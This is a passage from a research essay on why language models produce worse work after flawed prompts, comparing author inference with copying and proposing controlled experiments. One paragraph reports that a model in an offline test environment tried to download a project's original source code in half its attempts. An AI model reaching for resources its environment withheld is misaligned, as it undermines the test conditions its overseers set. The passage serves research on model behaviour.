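because the probabilities of the different kinds of writer add up to one. The competence estimate drops out. A model that had concluded the assistant was hopeless and a model that had formed no opinion would repeat the answer equally often, and so would a model that copied it with induction heads or took it to be correct information.

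The results rule out one simple version of author inference, in which a weak assistant makes a new, independent mistake each time. That version predicts a match rate of about 33%, far below most of the rates in the table. A model could still both repeat the old answer and expect the assistant to do badly on other questions. Testing for that requires a new question, preferably one to which the old mistake doesn't apply.

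The source of a mistake may matter too. When Nam and colleagues planted the opposite view on a controversial topic, the larger models switched sides in 28% of responses if the view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% if it came from the user. This could be because an assistant's past turns are better evidence about its next turn than the user's words are, or because the models were trained to be consistent.

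### Copying from training data

A model can reproduce a known bug that appears nowhere in its prompt. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* studied this with 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real, since-corrected bugs in open-source Java projects. Each prompt contained the code before the faulty line, and the study compared the model's next line with the original faulty line and its later correction. The paper's headline figure is that 44.44% of the bugs the model wrote were identical to the historical ones, but the counts in its main results give 415 of 1,043, or about 40%.

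The prompt didn't include the faulty line, so the model couldn't have copied it whole from there. The study attributes the identical bugs to memorised training data, and the differences between models support this. Identical lines made up 82.6% of GPT-4o's bugs (152 of 184) but only 15.0% of Gemma-7B's (18 of 120). On a newer collection, with faults from October 2021 to September 2023 that the models were less likely to have seen, GPT-4o's share dropped to 20.6% (117 of 567), while Gemma-7B's stayed similar at 19.4%.

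However, a model can also write an identical bug without having memorized it. In the study's opening example, the code compares two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, and the programmer mistakenly set up the second shape's iterator from `p1`. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. The line that sets up the first iterator presumably comes just before, so copying that line and changing too little would produce the bug. People make this error in the same way, which may be how it got into the project.

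The study also uses "bug" loosely. It never ran the code, and it counted a line as buggy if its text was closer to the faulty line than to the corrected one, so some lines that only resemble the faulty one may work.

Flaws in training data also affect qualities of code other than correctness. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found a strong correlation between the code smells, or signs of poor design, in model-written code and those in human-written code, and suggests that the training data causes them. Such flaws would appear after a good prompt as well as a bad one, so they aren't examples of a model matching the quality of its prompt.

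Memory of the original code may also have affected the ETH Zurich results, since the C and C++ projects are public. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download the original source code in 50% of its attempts, but the test environment had no network access. GLM 5.3, the only model whose reasoning the researchers could read, mentioned remembering the original in 64% of its attempts. But the secure and insecure versions of each task came from the same project with the same history, so memory could affect the success rate on both but can't by itself explain the 35.4-point gap between them.

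## Experiments that would separate the two explanations

Author inference and surface continuation predict the same output for most ordinary prompts, so separating them requires a prompt for which their predictions differ. The table gives predictions for nine tests. "Harm" means the model makes more errors on a new task than it does after a flawless prompt. "Learned pairs" is the strongest surface account, in which a model has learned a separate association between each sign of careless work and each kind of error. The last column assumes that the model's estimate of the writer's competence applies across subjects.

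| Test | Token copying | Concept copying | Learned pairs | Author inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inapplicable errors, same subject | No harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Inapplicable errors, distant subject | No harm | No harm | Little or no harm | Harm |
| Correct content in clumsy prose, then an unrelated question | No harm | No harm | Harm if clumsiness and errors went together in training | Mild harm |
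| Wrong content in polished prose, then an unrelated question | No harm | No harm | Little or no harm | Clear harm |
| Applicable errors in another language or format | Harm disappears | Harm remains | Harm shrinks | Harm remains |
| Inapplicable errors by someone other than the writer who continues | No harm | No harm | Same harm as with one writer | Much less harm than with one writer |
| Inapplicable errors, copying heads switched off | No harm | No harm | Harm remains | Harm remains |
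| Competence vector from one subject, used in another | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Many kinds of error change together |
| Training on errors clustered by writer or scattered | No difference | No difference | Difference only for subjects that appeared together | Difference for all subjects |

A model may do several of these things at once, so the experiments will usually measure how much harm there is rather than give a yes or no answer.

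### Errors the new task cannot repeat

The simplest test gives the model several solved problems followed by a new one, and varies only the solutions. In the first version, the solutions are all correct. In the second, they contain errors that the model could repeat in the new problem, such as loops that stop one item early when the new problem also needs a loop. In the third, they contain errors that the model could not repeat there. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison with insecure code and found no consistent harm from flaws that didn't apply to the new problem, though they could have missed a modest effect.

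The quantity of interest is the share of the harm that survives when the errors can't recur. If $e$ is the error rate on the new task, this transfer share is

$$T = \frac{e_{\text{inapplicable}} - e_{\text{clean}}}{e_{\text{applicable}} - e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gets 20% of new tasks wrong after clean examples and 45% wrong after applicable errors, an increase of 25 points. If it gets 22% wrong after inapplicable errors, the transfer share is 2/25, or 0.08, and the model is mostly repeating mistakes from the prompt. If it gets 38% wrong, the share is 18/25, or 0.72, and most of the increase comes from something more general than those particular mistakes.

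A high share counts against copying but not against learned pairs, because bugs of different kinds go together in ordinary code. Researchers would have to measure the share again with errors from a distant subject, such as wrong dates in history answers before a programming task. Learned pairs predict a share near zero. Author inference predicts a larger one, though it could be far below 0.72, since a person who is bad at history is probably only somewhat more likely to be bad at programming. A low share therefore wouldn't rule out author inference, because the training text may link the two skills only weakly. Data on how often the same people fail at both subjects would show how large a share to expect from author inference.

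The applicable and inapplicable errors also have to reflect equally badly on the writer. One way to ensure this is to use each set of errors in both conditions. Suppose that one set of solutions has loops that stop early and another rounds amounts of money wrongly. Only the loop errors apply to a new task with a loop and no rounding, and only the rounding errors apply to a task with rounding and no loop. Each set is then applicable to one task and inapplicable to the other, so when the results are averaged over both tasks, a difference between the conditions can't arise because one set is more blatant.

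### How many items the test needs

To compare two error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on separate sets of tasks, each condition needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

items. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For error rates of 20% and 25%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, which gives about 1,100 items per condition.

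| Error rates to tell apart | Items per condition |
|---|---|
| 22% and 38% | 125 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 |

It takes many more items to show that a two-point harm is real than to tell the two hypothetical outcomes apart. With 1,100 items per condition, a measured transfer share of 0.08 has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, so it would be compatible with both no transfer and a share of 0.2.

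Testing the model on the same tasks with each kind of prompt reduces the number of tasks needed, because only the tasks whose result changes carry information. If $d$ is the share of tasks whose result changes and $\delta$ is the difference in error rates, the number of tasks needed is $n \approx 7.84\,(d - \delta^2)/\delta^2$. If 10% of tasks go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, $d$ is 0.15, $\delta$ is 0.05, and about 460 tasks are enough.

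Models often change their answers in both directions for no good reason, which may explain the 5% that improve. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, but its accuracy on individual questions changed much more. For Mistral Large 3, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell by 3 points on average, but by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. The affected questions differed from model to model, and even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect.

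Some of any such change is due to chance. Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question without the nonsense and 20 with it, then repeatedly split the first group at random to see how much change would appear if the nonsense did nothing. They subtracted that amount from their results. A study of weak prompts needs the same correction and a condition with irrelevant text of the same length as the flawed text. Random flips mostly cancel in the average, so they mainly increase $d$ and the number of tasks needed. Chance is more likely to mislead a researcher who looks only at tasks that got worse, because some of them would have got worse anyway.

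### Controls for the ordinary causes

A flawed prompt may also do harm because it lacks information, because the model has seen little text like it, because it leaves the model with a broken beginning to finish, or because it seems to ask for flawed work. Four precautions deal with these causes in the test of inapplicable errors, and the other prompt tests can start from them:

1. Every version of the prompt gives the new task in full and in the same words.
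2. Researchers record the probability that the model assigns to each prompt, and compare flawed prompts with clean ones that the model finds equally improbable.
3. Each flawed solution is complete before the new task starts.
4. The prompt makes clear that someone will check the new answer for correctness. A further condition asks outright for work of the same quality as the examples, which shows what a model does when it takes flaws as a request.

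A base model doesn't follow instructions reliably, so a remark about checking may have little effect. A document meant to be free of errors, such as an answer key, works better.

Base and assistant models need separate tests because the same flaws are evidence about different writers, and because an assistant model assigns a high prior probability to the assistant being competent. As in the earlier example with one weak assistant in a thousand, three flawed examples might barely change its predictions even if author inference is right. The tests therefore need to vary the number of examples, up to ten or more. They should also put the flaws in the assistant's earlier turns in one version and in the user's in another.

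The assistant versions were also noisier than the base versions in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The average change per question, in either direction, was 3.7 points for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 6.3 for the assistant version. For Gemma 4 12B, it was 6.7 and 8.4. A correction calculated on a base model would be too small for its assistant version.

### Clumsy prose and wrong content

In most weak prompts, the wording and the content are both poor. An experiment can vary them separately by using four prompts, with right or wrong content in polished or clumsy prose. The model then answers a question on another topic, so that it can't repeat a mistake from the prompt. Graders mark only whether the answer is correct, because a clumsily worded answer to a clumsy prompt would fit either explanation.

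*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) provides a method for making a prompt's prose clumsy while keeping its information constant. It inserts errors in determiners (words like "a" and "the"), prepositions, verbs and spelling, which together make up 37–43% of the corrections in large collections of learners' English. It leaves the parts of the prompt that the task depends on unchanged.

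Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, made subtler changes to the writing. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, once in richer English typical of native speakers and once in plainer, still grammatical English typical of non-native speakers. Another pair of versions made the claims sound more or less confident. To check that the content had survived, the team used an automatic measure of factual consistency, where 1 is perfect. The four kinds of version scored between 0.895 and 0.982. The hesitant versions scored lowest, but their score rose to 0.935 when the team removed words such as "may" and "appears" before checking.

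Six language models reviewed the papers. The versions in richer English scored higher between 0.9 and 1.3 times as often as those in plainer English, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The confident versions scored higher between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the hesitant ones. When the team crossed the two changes on 126 papers, confidence still mattered much more than richness of English. The experiment measures how models judge a text, not how well they continue it, but it suggests that plain English alone is weak evidence of incompetence. A crossed test of prompt-matched quality might need visible mistakes or a great many items to detect any harm from prose.

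Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a preference for richer English. They told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to style, and those reviewers favoured the richer version by ratios between 2.2 and 6.8. The equivalent here is a condition that describes the writer as a beginner and asks the model to continue as that person would. If accuracy doesn't fall in that condition, a null result in the others is only weak evidence of no effect.

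The crossed design can also test learned pairs more strictly if researchers count several kinds of error. Under author inference, all evidence affects the errors through a single number $s$, which raises the log-odds of error $k$ by $v_k s$. Suppose that wrong content raises the log-odds of an arithmetic mistake by 0.6 and of a factual one by 0.3. Clumsy prose may have a smaller effect, but the ratio must still be two to one, for instance 0.2 and 0.1. Learned pairs allow any ratio. A different ratio would refute a single competence estimate but not author inference altogether, since a model could estimate command of English and reasoning separately.

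The test is misleading if the clumsy version is ambiguous, so people should check that they can still answer the question from it. An assistant model may also simplify its answer for a user who seems to struggle, so it helps to use questions with short answers that are clearly right or wrong. A base model continuing a page has no user to adapt to, so clumsy prose should reduce correctness more in a base model, if the model infers the writer's skill from the prose.

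Resemblance between the output and the prompt is poor evidence in either kind of model. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that adding the first sentence of an author's post to the prompt raised the score for matching that author from 22% to 50%, although the model had no other information about the author. The sentence contained the author's vocabulary and punctuation, and copying them was enough to make the model appear to know the author.

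### The same flaws in another language or format

Translating the flawed text into a different language from the task prevents the model from repeating a mistake by copying tokens. For example, the prompt might contain a bug in Python before a task in JavaScript, or incorrect sums written out in French before an English question that uses digits. If the same mistake still appears in the answer, the model has copied something more abstract than tokens. Feucht and colleagues found that concept heads carry a word's meaning from one language to another, which makes this kind of copying plausible.

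This version alone can't separate concept copying from author inference, because the harm should remain under both. Errors in another language that can't apply to the new task do separate them, because they leave no idea to copy, but an estimate of the writer's competence should still carry over. The effect of learned pairs should be weakest when the format is unusual, such as errors in a spreadsheet followed by an essay task, because few training documents link the two.

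The clean prompt has to switch languages too, because the unfamiliar switch may itself lower the quality. A human or machine translator may also correct a mistake or leave out a detail, so someone has to check that every flaw is still there after translation. The flawed solutions are complete, so the model has no broken beginning to continue. The implied request to follow the examples may seem weaker across languages, and the condition that asks outright for similar work would test this.

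Harm can also shrink because the model understands the second language less well and doesn't notice the errors. Asking it to find the errors in each language would test this. For a base model, the page should make clear that one bilingual person wrote it, because a page in two languages may well have two writers, and in that case author inference also predicts less harm. An assistant model has already learned that a user may write in one language and want an answer in another, so it may draw no conclusion about the writer from the switch.

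### Changing who wrote the flawed text

Author inference depends on who is writing, but copying does not. Suppose a shared notebook contains three entries signed by Anna, all with errors, and the model has to write the next one, which begins with either Anna's name or Ben's. The prompts differ only in that name. With the same two kinds of programmer as before, author inference predicts an error rate of 49% if Anna continues and 18% if Ben does, assuming that Ben's skill is unrelated to hers. On the learned-pairs account, the signs of carelessness on the page raise the error rate equally in both cases.

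The prompt should contain only errors that can't be repeated in the new task. Otherwise, an induction head could match the later "Anna" to the earlier ones and copy what followed them, and the harm would depend on the name even if the model made no estimate of Anna's skill.

Changing the name from Anna to Ben might alter the output for reasons unrelated to errors, so the test also needs Anna and Ben to continue after correct entries. For each name, the harm is the error rate after incorrect entries minus the rate after correct ones. The result is the harm when Anna continues minus the harm when Ben does. This combines four error rates instead of two, so detecting a five-point difference takes about 2,200 items per condition. Swapping the names across items removes the effect of any expectations attached to them. Because the preceding text is the same for both names, missing information, unfamiliar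 content and broken beginnings can't explain the difference. An implied request could explain it, because signing an entry "Anna" may seem to ask for an imitation of her. The notebook should therefore say that someone will mark each entry for correctness.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) came close to this test with assistant models. It placed the same wrong answer in either the user's message or the model's own reply and measured how often the model then reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is $1 - a_{\text{own}}/a_{\text{user}}$, where $a_{\text{own}}$ is the accuracy when the error is in the model's reply and $a_{\text{user}}$ is the accuracy when it is in the user's message. It averaged 64.5% over 14 models, so on average the models corrected errors in their own replies only about a third as often as errors in the user's message.

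Author inference predicts this gap, because an assistant's own mistake is evidence about the assistant. But the position of the error changed along with its author. After the user's error, the model starts a new reply, while after its own error, it continues from a sentence that could end the reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary the two separately and limits his claim to conversational role, not authorship. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, in which corrections are common, reduced the blind spot by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average across the models. Part of the gap is therefore a habit of not correcting its own errors. A reattribution test should ask a new question, so that the model has nothing to correct.

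Researchers can also vary only a stated level of skill, without naming the writer. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to multiple-choice questions in medicine, law and mathematics, saying that a person of a certain rank thought a given answer was correct. They tested 11 models, using four ranks in each field. On one medical test, a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% right without the line. When the line endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 1.9 points if the person was a first-year medical student, 3.3 for a third-year student, 9.3 for a chief resident and 35.6 for a board-certified physician.

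So models can respond to different degrees of expertise in a source. That isn't yet evidence about their own competence, since any sensible reader gives more weight to a physician's opinion. Here, the line would describe the writer of the flawed entries, and the experiment would measure the model's errors on a new question.

On the same test, Qwen-2.5-14B did 18.1 points better when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer than when there was no endorsement. A wrong hint should not help, so the extra line presumably changed something else, such as how the model interpreted the question format. A fair comparison therefore needs the line in both versions of the prompt.

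For a base model, the writers' names or ranks must appear in the text itself, as in a forum thread or a signed notebook. In an assistant model, the turns already assign text to speakers, so a note attributing the earlier answers to another assistant conflicts with the turn labels. Assistant models have also been trained to review other people's work, so they may do better after errors attributed to someone else only because they have switched to checking.

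### Switching off the copying heads

If the harm comes from copying, disabling the heads that copy should remove it. Halawi and colleagues narrowed the gap between correct and wrong examples by ablating five heads, but all their wrong examples contained errors that the model could repeat. Adding errors it could not repeat would make the result easier to interpret.

In the invented example with a transfer share of 0.72, 18 of the 25 points of harm don't depend on repetition, so disabling every copying head should remove only the other 7, lowering the error rate after applicable errors from 45% to about 38%. The rate after inapplicable errors should stay at 38%. With a transfer share of 0.08, the rate after applicable errors should drop from 45% to about 22%.

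These predictions apply only if copying stops, and removing the five best-scoring heads is not enough to stop it. Researchers should disable the heads that copy tokens, those that copy meanings and those that retrieve rules such as "add one". Before the main test, they should check that the model can no longer repeat random tokens, reproduce a paraphrased mistake or continue a series of off-by-one sums. To control for general damage, they should also test the effect of disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers. In both cases, they should replace each head's output with its average instead of zero. The prompts and precautions are the same as in the first test, so the ordinary causes affect the intact and altered models alike. Researchers should compare the change in harm, because disabling heads may also cause more errors on clean prompts.

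The ablation is informative only if the harm from inapplicable errors remains. If the harm disappears, author inference could still be correct, because the removed heads, which look back at earlier text, may also supply the evidence about its writer. The test also can't distinguish author inference from learned pairs, since neither needs copying.

Bajaj and colleagues found that assistant training hardly changes induction scores, so experiments may be able to use the same heads in a base model and its assistant version. But the scores measure where the heads attend, not how much later layers depend on their output, so the share of harm due to copying could still differ greatly between the two models.

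### Moving a competence vector between subjects

If a model estimates the writer's competence, that one estimate should affect its accuracy across subjects. Researchers can test this by building a vector from one subject, such as the average difference in activations between correct and buggy solutions to the same programming problems. They can then add it while the model answers history questions after a prompt containing errors that don't apply to those questions. Author inference predicts that adding the vector will restore much of the lost accuracy and that subtracting it will increase many unrelated kinds of error. Karvonen did something similar with a skill vector, but only within chess. As in that work, an improvement would be stronger evidence than a decline.

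A vector computed from a model's activations on correct and buggy code may reflect differences in the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids this problem by having the model read the same text twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Any difference in activations then comes from the description. The equivalent experiment here would present the same correct function once as a beginner's work and once as a senior engineer's.

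The same work shows why finding a vector in several subjects isn't enough to establish that it represents competence. It extracted a small set of persona directions separately in each of four domains and measured how much the sets overlap, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and two random sets would score 0.0008. The persona sets scored 0.513, but writing-style sets built the same way scored 0.801, since formal writing looks much the same in medicine and in code. The better test was to compare the shared persona directions with the shared style directions, which overlapped by only 0.182. A competence vector should have similarly low overlap with vectors for style, topic and how ordinary the text is.

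Descriptions also have a weakness, because they tell the model what it would otherwise have to infer. Mammen and colleagues built their vector without labels, from correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student. Subtracting it made models less likely to follow a physician's wrong endorsement. So a direction built from style alone changed how models responded to a stated title, which is some evidence for a shared representation of expertise. But Mammen and colleagues built and used each vector in the same subject, and they report no comparison with a random vector. A stronger test would be to build the vector from unlabelled mistakes in one subject and use it in another.

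Tsui's steering study is a useful template for these experiments. He built a direction for conversational role from one set of maths problems, applied it to two others, and compared it at several strengths with its opposite and with a random vector of the same length. In most cases, the models corrected their own errors more often as the strength increased. At the highest strength, one model's accuracy on the simplest problems fell from 48.6% to 27.3%, so testing only one strong setting can hide an effect.

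If adding a vector restores accuracy, missing information wasn't the cause, because the vector adds no facts about the task. Other ordinary causes would remain possible, since the vector may represent familiar text, a working beginning or examples to follow. To exclude these, researchers can build the vector from complete texts that are equally probable and also test it on prompts without examples. The vector could also represent confidence or effort, in which case it should help about as much after a clean prompt as after a flawed one, whereas a competence vector should help mainly after a flawed one.

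*Represented but misread* (2026) concludes that the training that turns a base model into an assistant changes how the model reads out what it represents. A competence direction could therefore exist in both versions but affect the output of only one. Each version needs its own vector and steering test, and steering one version with the other's vector would show whether the representation or its use has changed.

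### Two corpora with the same local statistics

Controlling the training text is the most direct way to find out where a model's competence estimate comes from. Suppose every document has two sections of three short items each, drawn from arithmetic, spelling, history and unit conversion. In the clustered corpus, one writer produces both sections. One writer in five is weak and gets half the items wrong, and the others get a tenth wrong. To make the scattered corpus, researchers cut every document between its sections and join each first half to the second half of another document, keeping the combinations of subjects the same.

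Every section then occurs word for word in both corpora, with the same error rates and the same runs of errors within a section. Only the link between the two sections differs. After a first section with three wrong answers, the best estimate of the chance of an error in the next item is 49% in the clustered corpus and 18% in the scattered one. A network that learns only local patterns would behave the same way after training on either corpus.

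The training data has one more restriction, which separates author inference from learned pairs: no document combines arithmetic with history, though each appears with spelling and with unit conversion. A network that learned separate associations between pairs of subjects could not have learned that wrong sums go with wrong dates, so after bad arithmetic it should predict an error rate of about 18% for history. A network that estimates the writer's competence should predict closer to 49%. Joshi and colleagues used an earlier version of this design, synthetic arithmetic with reliable and unreliable agents, but their network could read the agent's name, whereas here it has to judge the writer from the errors.

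*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) gives a reason to add a neutral baseline. The team fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that carried one of two random tags. Only the statements with one of the tags agreed with the rest of the data. When the model later trained on new statements, it absorbed more from those with the reliable tag. On one test, though, it learned even more from statements with a tag it had never seen, and the team couldn't explain why. In the corpus experiment, a third network trained on single sections would show what happens without information about links. In the team's comparison of pretrained models of different sizes, the difference between the two tags first became noticeable at about a billion parameters. It also appeared in models they trained from scratch, but a null result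 from a single small network would still be weak evidence.

The ordinary causes are easy to control here because each item contains everything needed to answer it, each wrong answer is complete, and nobody makes a request. The combination of arithmetic and history is deliberately unfamiliar, but it is equally unfamiliar to the comparison network, which is trained on the scattered corpus. If both networks do worse on history after bad arithmetic, something other than clustering by writer causes the drop.

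A positive result would show that clustering is enough to produce a competence estimate, but not that ordinary text has enough clustering or that large language models formed an estimate for this reason. In the invented corpus, a weak writer is equally weak at everything, which is surely not true of real people. Researchers could gradually weaken the link between subjects to find where the network stops using it, then compare that point with how strongly people's errors in different subjects are correlated in real documents. Results from fine-tuning an existing model on the two corpora would be harder to interpret, since the model's pretraining already included whatever clustering the internet has.

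Both networks are base models. To study assistants, researchers would give each network the same further training on correct answers and then repeat the arithmetic and history test. If the harm disappears from the network trained on the clustered corpus, a long run of errors or a competence vector may bring it back. That would mean the further training had hidden the network's estimate of the writer's competence but not removed it.
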